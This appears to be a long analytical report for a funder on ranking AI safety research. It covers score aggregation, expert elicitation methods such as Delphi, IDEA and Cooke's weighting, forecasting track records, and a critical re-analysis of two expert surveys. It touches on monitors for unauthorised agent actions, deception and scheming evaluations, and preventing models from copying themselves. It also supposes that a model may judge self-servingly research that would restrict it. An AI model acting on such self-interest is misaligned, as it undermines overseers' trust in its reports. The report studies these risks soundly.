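Few raters can estimate these ratios with any confidence, so many exercises use ratings from 1 to 5 instead. The survey of 105 AI safety areas, for example, combined ratings of importance and tractability into a "promise" score. The funder then has to decide whether to add or multiply the ratings, and the choice can change which option ranks first. Here are three options with their average ratings for importance and tractability.

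| Option | Ratings | Sum | Product | Product if the scale runs from 0 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 and 2 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 3 and 3.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 5 |
| C | 3.1 and 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.61 | 4.41 |

A beats B if the funder adds and loses if the funder multiplies. A product rewards balance, and A has one low rating.

The comparison between A and C is more worrying because the winner depends on how the scale is numbered. On the 1-to-5 scale, A has the higher product, 10 against 9.61. If the organisers number the same five boxes from 0 to 4, A's ratings become 4 and 1, C's become 2.1 and 2.1, and C wins by 4.41 to 4, even though no rater has changed their mind. Subtracting one point halves a rating of 2 but removes only a fifth of a rating of 5, so the change reduces A's product by a larger proportion than C's. Sums don't have this problem, since every option loses the same two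 points.

But a sum can still be wrong, because the value of a point hasn't been defined. Suppose each extra point of importance means ten times as much harm and each extra point of tractability means twice as much progress. Then A is 100 times as important as B, while B is 2.8 times as tractable as A, so A is about 35 times better. With the same ratings but the two multipliers swapped, B is about 8 times better.

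80,000 Hours solved this by scoring on a logarithmic scale, where each point stands for a fixed multiple, and then adding the scores. Effective Altruism Concepts' *three factor framework for focus area selection* describes this approach and notes that 80,000 Hours urges caution about the results. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so the sum has a meaning. An AI safety survey could do something similar by printing the multiples next to the boxes. A label such as "4: ten times as much expected harm as 3" is clumsy, but raters would know what they are being asked.

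CHNRI scores face the same choice. The formula averages the criteria, although most of them describe steps that all have to succeed. Take two questions from the published pneumonia list: the one on WHO's strategy for respiratory infections, and the development of low-cost pneumococcal vaccines. With equal weights, the strategy question has the higher average, 77.2 against 75.6. If we multiply the five scores as fractions, the vaccines win by 0.227 to 0.210, because the strategy question scored only 36 for burden reduction. (The products are not probabilities of success. Yoshida and colleagues call the scores a measure of "collective optimism".)

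Multiplying scores generally makes sense when failure on one criterion would make the others worthless, provided the scores are real quantities or at least have a meaningful zero. Adding makes sense when the benefits don't depend on each other. For example, a project might produce a usable monitor and also train two researchers, and the training still counts if the monitor fails.

### Criteria that health lists lack

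AI safety research can make AI systems more capable, including in dangerous ways, so a ranking needs a criterion for this risk. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. Hendrycks and his co-author turned a similar idea into a check on each research area, called a "capabilities externalities analysis". They prefer research on honesty, which means a model outputs only what it holds to be true, to research on truthfulness, which also requires the model to be accurate. Making models more accurate makes them more capable in general. They think even honesty research has some risk, since a lie detector could uncover hidden knowledge that lets people draw more advanced abilities out of a model.

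Capability risk doesn't belong in a product of scores, because some research may do net harm and a product of positive factors is never negative. Suppose a project would avoid 8 units of expected harm but has a 5% chance of speeding up a dangerous capability, which would cause 200 units of harm. That chance adds 10 units of expected harm, so the project's net benefit is −2 units. An average of ratings would hide this, because three fives and a one for capability risk still average 4.

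A minimum score is a rougher alternative. The CHNRI method lets stakeholders set a minimum for each criterion, and an option that falls below one can't be a priority, however well it scores on the others. Stakeholders have typically set these minimums at 25% to 30%, which almost every option passes. A foundation that wants a minimum score to work as a veto would have to set it high enough to exclude some options.

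The chance that developers adopt a result has a closer counterpart in health research, deliverability, which is whether services could provide a treatment. Rudan's longer list of possible criteria also includes "potential for translation". But the developers who would use a safety method compete with one another, and the method may make their product worse. Hendrycks and his co-author include this problem among the criticisms of power-averseness but don't rate it. They say a model that avoids power could be worth less commercially and especially in war, and ask what military would want one. The same property helps the area rate well on capability risk, because limiting a model's options tends to make it less capable. The criteria of adoption and capability risk will often conflict, because developers most readily adopt methods that also improve the product.

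A funder also needs to know whether a result will hold for more capable models. Hendrycks and his co-author again raise this as a criticism but do not score it, noting that future models could get around current techniques for detecting dishonesty. The nearest medical case is probably antibiotic resistance, but most health exercises can assume that the disease will be much the same in ten years. Hendrycks and his co-author do ask, for every area, whether general progress in AI will make the problem easier or harder. That question is separate from durability, because progress might solve a problem without any safety research, in which case even a durable result would add little.

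A method helps only if it works, is adopted and keeps working on later models, so the funder should multiply the probabilities of these three steps. A lie detector built for today's models might have an 80% chance of working, a 60% chance of adoption if it works, and a 10% chance of still working on models two years later. A containment method might have chances of 40%, 40% and 50%. Averaging favours the detector, 50% to 43%, but its chance of passing all three steps is 4.8%, against 8% for the containment method. Raters should judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Otherwise, a rater who doubts that the detector will work may also mark down its adoption for that reason, which counts the doubt twice.

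### False precision

These numbers can make guesses look like measurements. In the pneumonia list, the research questions ranked 9th to 16th lie within 1.1 points of one another. If all 45 experts gave informed answers throughout, and one of them switched every answer about burden reduction for the 16th question from no to yes, its score would rise by about 0.7 points, bringing it level with the 11th. Differences this small are not a good reason to choose one of those questions over another.

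Defenders of explicit criteria can answer that a funder who refuses to score options still ranks them, using criteria that nobody else can check. In the pneumonia exercise, for example, the team published the scores on each criterion, so outsiders can find out which options' ranks depend on the weights. They could not do this with a programme officer's general impression, which may well rest on the same guesses and be just as sensitive to them.

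This is a good argument for writing down the criteria and publishing the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. If the whole panel overrates a method because it works well on today's models, the method will get a high score with high agreement. Reproducibility is also partly an open question. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, list the claim that CHNRI-style scoring gives more reproducible rankings than unstructured panels as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Once criteria are public, applicants can also write their proposals to match them.

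A foundation can keep most of the benefit of scoring by reporting broad bands instead of ranks, and by checking which options stay near the top when the weights change and when scores are multiplied instead of added. It can fund those options with some confidence that their position doesn't depend on the scoring method, though the experts' guesses may still be wrong. Options that move in and out of the top group are effectively tied, so the foundation can choose among them on other grounds, such as whether they rest on different assumptions from the projects it has already picked. Rudan would probably accept this approach, since he calls it a misconception that the CHNRI method tells funders where to invest.

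## Asking experts for their judgements

Suppose the foundation wants to know the chance that a new monitor will still catch 90% of unauthorised actions by agents released two years from now. It could email the question to 200 researchers, or put eight of them in a room for a day. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for health economists, compares five formal procedures between these extremes. They differ mainly in whether experts see one another's answers, whether they discuss them, and whether some experts' answers count more than others'.

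### Surveys, Delphi and IDEA

A single-round survey takes the least work, because the organisers only have to write the questions, send them out once and average the answers. Nobody sees anyone else's reply, so a famous researcher can't sway the others, and averaging partly cancels errors that differ from person to person.

But experts who misread a question never find out, and wording can change their answers a lot. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The two questions are close to equivalent, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises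 against mailing questionnaires to a large group when the aim is to measure uncertainty.

The Delphi method adds further rounds. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise. The process stops after a set number of rounds or when the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to limit the influence of status, and sharing the reasons is meant to expose misunderstandings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three such rounds with 272 experts.

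Rudan and Sheikh credit the Delphi method to Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, who published it in 1963. Their experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American munitions production. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at the start, and only about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody could check whether the experts had moved towards the right number. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues cite reviews which found that convergence in Delphi doesn't necessarily bring accuracy. They think real improvement depends on experts seeing one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

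The IDEA protocol lets the experts talk. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates.
4. The experts discuss their differences, in person or online.
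5. Each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

The private first estimate keeps early speakers from setting the range. The discussion clears up ambiguous terms, such as whether an "unauthorised action" includes reading a file the agent didn't need. Because the final estimate is anonymous, nobody has to defend an earlier position or pretend to agree.

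For quantities, the facilitator usually asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate, and finally asks how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. According to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, asking in this order produces less overconfident ranges than asking for fixed percentiles.

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Over four years, 150 participants answered questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most people who changed their estimates after discussion moved towards what actually happened. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so a second attempt alone might have helped. People who commented more and shared more sources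 were also more accurate, but they may have been more diligent to begin with.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. To measure this, the organisers also ask *seed questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or will soon learn. A panel typically gets 10 to 15 of them. Hemming and colleagues advise that seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the main questions, use the same format, and be neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard.

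For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bands in about those proportions. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the formula for the mismatch over N seed questions:

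mismatch = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here each p is the stated probability of a band and each s is the share of true answers that fell into it. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The organisers calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

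An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges. The *information score* therefore rewards answers that concentrate probability in a small part of the range that the whole panel's answers cover. If g is the share of that range lying in each band, the score on one question is

information = p₁ ln(p₁/g₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/g₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/g₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/g₄)

and the organisers average it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

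Take two invented experts who each answer ten seed questions. B gives much narrower ranges than A. (For simplicity, each range sits in the middle of the panel's overall range, with the median halfway.)

| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width of the 90% range, as a share of the overall range | 25% | 10% |
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
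| Information score | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 82% | 18% |

About one true answer in ten should fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. Two fell outside A's ranges and four outside B's, which cuts B's calibration score to an eighth of A's. B's narrower ranges make up for only part of that loss. If A gives the monitor a 10% chance of passing the foundation's test and B gives it 70%, the weighted average is 21%, while a plain average would be 40%.

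With so few questions, a single answer can change the weights substantially. If one of the two answers that fell below B's ranges had been just inside the lower half of its range, B's calibration score would be 0.31 and B's weight would rise from 18% to 41%.

The software usually chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions, which can leave one person with all the weight. This happened in the Asian carp study, which was about an invasive fish in Lake Erie. Eleven specialists answered seed questions about other fish, such as how much of the smallmouth bass's diet was round goby. The optimised weights were zero for ten of them. A foundation might find it hard to defend relying on the remaining expert if that person also wanted a grant.

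### Performance weights against equal weights

A fair comparison uses questions that did not help set the weights. The quantities these studies try to estimate rarely become known, so researchers split the seed questions. With ten seed questions, they set the weights on eight, test on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible splits. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 42 of 49.

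In the larger comparison, equal weights had the better average calibration score on the test questions, 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights still scored better overall because their ranges were narrower, which gave them a higher information score. A funder who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights from this evidence.

Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but later found none across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that removing a single question biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each, so the two experts deserve equal weight. If one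 of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expects heads, and the test then scores the weighted combination on the removed tail.

Bolger and Rowe objected in 2015 that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on performance. He and his colleagues later tested the objection by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score landed in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced two or three. They still expect luck to adequately explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

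Cooke has a stake in the method, and the tests by other teams are less impressive. Hanea and colleagues found that his weights gave a slight, non-significant improvement. Hemming and colleagues applied them to 13 predictions about the Great Barrier Reef made by 58 people in eight groups. The best weighting schemes usually gave more informative answers than equal weights, with about the same calibration, but the team concluded that nobody can count on an improvement in advance.

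Asking experts for ranges may improve estimates more than weighting the experts does. Cooke and colleagues found that combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median typically gave errors about a third smaller than averaging their best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

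Averaging the ends of the ranges is even worse. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. If half of a panel expects a safety method to fail completely on future models and half expects it to work, the foundation should keep both possibilities in the combined answer.

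### Seed questions when nobody knows the answer

Good seed questions resemble the questions of interest. Since no past cases show which research prevents harm, the foundation can only test people on other kinds of questions.

An organiser could use seed questions about upcoming events, such as how many security incidents involving AI agents a public database will record next quarter, or how often a forthcoming model will leave its authorised scope in a standard test. Hanea and colleagues used questions that resolved within a year, and groups made up of the previous year's best forecasters outperformed the others each year, though not by a statistically significant margin. People who follow current systems closely and know the limits of their knowledge tend to do well on such questions. But someone can also do well by extrapolating last quarter's figures, with no idea whether a monitor would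 have stopped the incidents.

Forecasts of research results come closer to the foundation's question. The foundation could ask its current grantees for unpublished results, such as how much a monitor's detection rate fell when an agent reasoned in Swahili, and have the panel predict them. In a similar economics study by DellaVigna and Pope in 2018, 208 academics predicted how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a dull task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters' predictions, and academics with more citations did no better than the rest.

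Experts with a feel for which experiments work will do well on such questions. But the foundation would learn little from their answers about whether a developer would adopt the monitor, which may be the step most likely to fail between the research and any reduction in harm. Relying on these questions would also favour work with quick, measurable results, and the organisers would have to exclude anyone who had heard the results from a colleague.

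The third substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021. It scores each forecaster on how well they predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and reason well, the best strategy is to do the same. Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers later became known, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as rewarding people for predicting the actual outcomes.

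If both groups make the same mistake on a question that never resolves, the forecasters who also make it get the best scores. Someone who has noticed a flaw in a popular method would maximise their score by predicting the popular view. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, where much of a panel may have read the same papers and worked at the same few companies.

*Peer prediction* covers a wider family of methods that score people by comparing their answers with other people's. Some versions can reward a minority. In Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004), each expert gives an answer and also estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted:

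score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30% of a panel say that a monitor will fail on the next generation of agents, but the panel predicted on average that only 15% would say so. That answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69. The opposite answer scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19, although most of the panel gave it. The reasoning is that people who know something unusual expect to be outnumbered, so a surprisingly common answer may reflect information. But it could also reflect a new fashion that the others haven't noticed, and the formula would score both the same way. Experts may also struggle to trust a score they can't check.

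The foundation should probably start by weighting the experts equally and check their estimates against unpublished research results. If most of those results fall outside an expert's ranges, the foundation has a reason to discount that person's estimates of whether other methods will work, but no comparable reason to discount their views on adoption.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress can eventually be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The experts' median forecast for when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Across four AI questions,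 covering the Olympiad, other competition mathematics, exam questions and reading long texts, the experts on average gave the actual outcomes about a 25% chance, and the superforecasters about 10%.

So both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less. A few related questions are a small sample, though, because one surprise about how fast language models improve could have thrown off the forecasts on all of them. Across all the tournament's short-run questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

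The tournament also asked about the chance of human extinction from AI this century. The AI experts' median estimate was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of the long-run risk, so short-run accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement.

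In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it repeatedly asks the same experts new questions. The panel should eventually provide a much better record of individuals' accuracy than a single tournament can, but many of its questions concern 2030 or later.

Even an excellent record of forecasting AI progress would not show that someone can judge research. An expert can forecast a benchmark score by extending a trend that thousands of researchers and billions of dollars are already driving. Judging a grant requires comparing what would happen with the project and without it, and only one of those outcomes will happen. A forecaster might correctly predict that agents will work unsupervised for a week by next year and still not know which monitor would catch a misbehaving agent. The record is more relevant to narrower questions, such as when a method will become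 obsolete, and the foundation could ask good forecasters those questions separately.

### Who is on the panel

Experts tend to know most about the fields they would like the foundation to fund. In a 2017 study of grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health, Danielle Li found that reviewers favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, but were also better at telling which of those applications were good. Li estimated that the reviewers' extra knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them.

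Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, and found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Experts don't always favour their own field, so the foundation can't just subtract a point from everyone's rating of their own area. Leaving the specialists out would lose their knowledge. Instead, the foundation can record who works on what, calculate each area's score with and without its own specialists, and look into the cases where the difference is large.

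Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panellists may hold positions in organisations with an interest in AI policy, and argue that anonymity and averaging limit any resulting bias. Anonymity frees panellists from having to please an employer, but it does not correct for a sincere belief that their own line of work matters most. Averaging offsets that bias only if other panellists lean the other way.

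Shared training and employers also reduce how much a large panel adds. If n experts have equally large errors, and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the panel is worth about

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent experts. Twenty people with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two, and with a correlation of 0.1 about seven. If the foundation already has twenty interpretability researchers from three companies, a security engineer and someone who has run an audit would probably add more than another twenty like them. Hemming and colleagues report that groups of 5 to 12 usually capture most of the benefit of averaging. In their reef study some individuals beat the group, but nobody could have picked them out by their credentials. That is a good argument for recruiting widely and against choosing the most eminent names.

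Non-response can matter even more. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. Suppose 15% of the people on a foundation's list reply, and 60% of them call monitoring a top priority. The true share of the list could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the non-respondents agree, to 94%, if all of them do. It is unlikely to be near either end, but we can't tell from the replies alone where it lies. People also drop out between rounds. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that 58 of the 76 participants recruited for the reef study completed the second round.

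Sending more invitations doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep ignoring them. The foundation would do better to draw a random sample of perhaps 40 non-responders, offer them a proper fee to answer a three-question version of the survey, and see whether their answers differ from those already collected. It can also compare early replies with late ones, since late repliers may resemble people who never reply, but this is a weaker check.

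### AI systems as forecasters and judges

AI systems are cheap enough to ask about every option on a list. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of forecasts on real-world questions, with an error score of 0.081 against 0.101. Developers have replaced their models several times since, so the size of that gap is now weak evidence about current systems.

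Some models were better than specialists at predicting research results even earlier. Luo and colleagues (2024) showed neuroscientists and language models pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Wen and colleagues (2025) gave experts in language processing pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a benchmark. The experts were right 49% of the time, and a model trained for the task was right 64% of the time. Models without that training did no better than chance.

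The experts' 49% is a reason to doubt any panel that ranks ideas before anyone has tried them. An experiment by Si and colleagues (2025) also supports this doubt. They had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by people and some by a language model. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher before anyone carried them out, but those ideas' scores fell further once reviewers saw the finished projects, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several measures.

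A trained model learns to predict whatever its developers could measure, such as benchmark results, which are only distantly related to preventing harm. Ten copies of one model share nearly all their errors, so by the formula above they are worth little more than one expert. Rudan and Sheikh suggest that researchers test the hypothesis that experts and language models together judge more consistently than experts alone. The foundation could test this cheaply by having a model answer the same questions about unpublished results as the panel. It should use models from more than one developer and be wary of a model's judgement of research that would restrict that model or its successors.

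## What two large expert exercises on AI found

O'Brien and colleagues asked a large panel of experts to rate a long list of technical AI research areas, while Saeri and colleagues asked a different large panel to judge a long list of AI risks. A foundation could use the first study for ideas about what to fund and the second for a sense of which harms matter most, but both sets of numbers need checking first.

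### The survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and received answers from 53, about one in ten. The survey ran from 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025. In February the team approached another 45 people because some of the survey's 20 categories had attracted few answers. Roughly half of the respondents who described themselves worked in academia, and only one named a government as their main employer.

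Each expert chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas inside them on two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact). The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". An area's "promise" score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, so the maximum is 25.

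These are the five areas with the highest scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which new abilities models gain as they grow ("emergence") | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
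| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The wording limits what a funder can learn from these scores. The importance question assumes that somebody has solved the problem and that people use the solution, so the promise score doesn't account for the chance of adoption. Experts who strongly agree may still differ on the size of the effect, since one may think an area could halve the risk and another that it could cut it by a fifth. The $10 million is also for a single area, and that is our foundation's whole budget, so the ratings are little help in judging what five grants of $2 million would achieve.

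Respondents also didn't have to rate side effects. One worried in the comments that research on emergence could speed up dangerous capabilities enough to offset its safety benefits, but this concern did not affect the top-ranked score that emergence research received.

Some areas scored high on importance and much lower on tractability. The gap is widest for access control, which means hardening the routes by which people and programs can reach a model's parameters (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability). Next come the integrity of hardware and software supply chains (4.57 and 3.00) and understanding how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50). The detailed results list six more:

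- preventing a model from copying itself to other machines (4.00 and 2.75)
- protecting a model's stored parameters and the keys to them (4.50 and 3.25)
- confidential computing and the isolation of computing environments (4.57 and 3.43)
- detecting tampered models or poisoned training data (4.00 and 3.00)
- getting models to reveal what they know (4.25 and 3.25)
- using weaker AI systems step by step to help train stronger ones (4.00 and 3.22)

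O'Brien and colleagues describe such areas as not tractable at this scale, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. A rating of 3 means "neutral", and only access control and self-copying averaged below 3. On the others, the experts were neutral or leaned towards thinking that $10 million would bring real progress.

### How few people the ranking rests on

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, the area would have ranked sixth.

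Only three or four experts rated each of the three evaluation areas in the top five. These areas belong to the same category, and experts chose a category and then went through its areas, so the same people probably rated all three. Four of the top five places may therefore reflect the opinions of about eight people. This also weakens the paper's broader finding that evaluations dominate the top of the list, since a few enthusiasts in one category could produce much of that pattern.

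Nobody rated all 105 areas, so an area could also rank high because its raters were generous. There is some evidence against this for emergence, because its three raters were probably the same three who gave another area in its category only 2.33 for importance. That area was the theoretical limits of the "transformer" design behind most language models.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of their ranking because they had too few answers. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety outside language models. The 29 included methods for reducing the concentration of power through AI and evaluations of AI systems' ability to do AI research. Their absence from the ranked table of 76 areas does not mean that respondents rated them low. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the original list.

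Two areas in the published top 15 don't meet the paper's stated rule, which requires an average of at least 4 on both questions. Safety in interactions among several agents, ranked 11th, has a tractability score of 3.86, and how language models reason, ranked 12th, has a score of 3.50. The reasoning area appears both in the table of most promising areas and in the table of important but difficult ones. Applying the rule to the full results would replace these two areas with communication protocols and information asymmetries among agents, currently ranked 16th, and aligning AI with several value systems at once, currently ranked 19th. The first ten places would stay the same.

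Averages can also hide disagreement among experts. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, twelve people rated the tractability of building AI architectures that researchers can formally verify. Their ratings had an average of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97. The only set of twelve whole-number ratings that fits both figures is five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. The area ranks 45th, in the middle of the list, even though five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress and three strongly disagreed.

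Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. The paper treats this as a strong signal, but it would be surprising if they had found none. The average respondent rated about ten areas, all in categories they had chosen themselves, and many were invited because they had written papers on one of the areas.

Some of the advice to funders goes beyond the ratings. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues recommend dangerous-capability evaluations, "scalable oversight tools" and multi-agent work for budgets under $10 million, and describe these areas as underfunded relative to the risk. But they didn't ask the panel how much money each area already receives. The survey also has its own category for scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and the five areas in it rank 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. The recommendation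 may refer to tools for monitoring agents, which ranked high, but a funder who took "scalable oversight" in its usual sense would be funding work the panel rated much lower.

### A correction for small samples

A perfect average from three people is weaker evidence than a slightly lower average from sixteen. One way to allow for this, called *shrinkage*, is to add some imaginary raters to every area, each of whom gives the average score for the whole survey. This pulls an area with few real raters strongly towards the overall average and barely moves one with many.

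Across the 76 ranked areas, the mean of all the individual ratings is 3.86 for importance and 3.55 for tractability. With n real raters and four imaginary ones,

corrected average = (n × area's average + 4 × overall average) ÷ (n + 4)

For emergence, importance becomes (3 × 5.00 + 4 × 3.86) ÷ 7 = 4.35, and tractability becomes (4 × 4.25 + 4 × 3.55) ÷ 8 = 3.90. The promise score falls from 21.25 to about 17.0. Monitoring agents had nine raters on both questions, so its score falls less, from 19.70 to 17.7, and it moves into first place.

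| Area | Published rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring agents | 4 | 17.7 | 1 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 6 | 17.6 | 2 |
| Emergence | 1 | 17.0 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception | 3 | 16.8 | 4 |
| Measuring multi-agent systems | 7 | 16.6 | 5 (tied) |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 16.6 | 5 (tied) |
| Weapons evaluations | 2 | 16.3 | 8 |
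| Cyberattack evaluations | 5 | 16.3 | 9 |

Research on evaluation methods in general rises the most, from 14th to joint fifth, because 14 people rated its importance and 15 rated its tractability. Weapons evaluations, which had three raters, fall from second to eighth.

Using four imaginary raters is an assumption. The ideal number is the typical variance of the answers about a single area divided by the variance of the areas' true averages, so four would be right if these variances were 1 and 0.25. Adding two imaginary raters is enough to put the monitoring of agents first, but with eight, the search for hidden capabilities overtakes it. The ranking depends less on the overall averages. If we replace them with round figures of 4.0 and 3.7, monitoring gets 18.1, hidden capabilities 17.8 and emergence 17.6, in the same order as before.

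So the case for monitoring agents is reasonably strong, as is the case for searching for hidden capabilities, on which the 16 raters agreed more than on almost anything else. Emergence's published first place is not well supported. But most of the corrected scores in the table are within a point of one another, so the foundation should treat them as a group. The correction also can't account for the 462 people who didn't answer or for experts' tendency to favor their own field.

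### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues had a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, including 12 people from governments and nine from leading AI companies. They could trace 826 invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey. The other 109 experts presumably came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, for which no response rate can be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than other experts.

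The three Delphi rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. As defined earlier, catastrophic harm means outcomes such as more than a million deaths.

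The team summarised each distribution as a severity score, calculated by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which gives a score of 2.55. The table shows the five risks with the highest scores under business as usual, with 95% intervals in brackets.

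| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

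Three of the five are tied, and all the intervals for catastrophe overlap, so the order within the table means very little.

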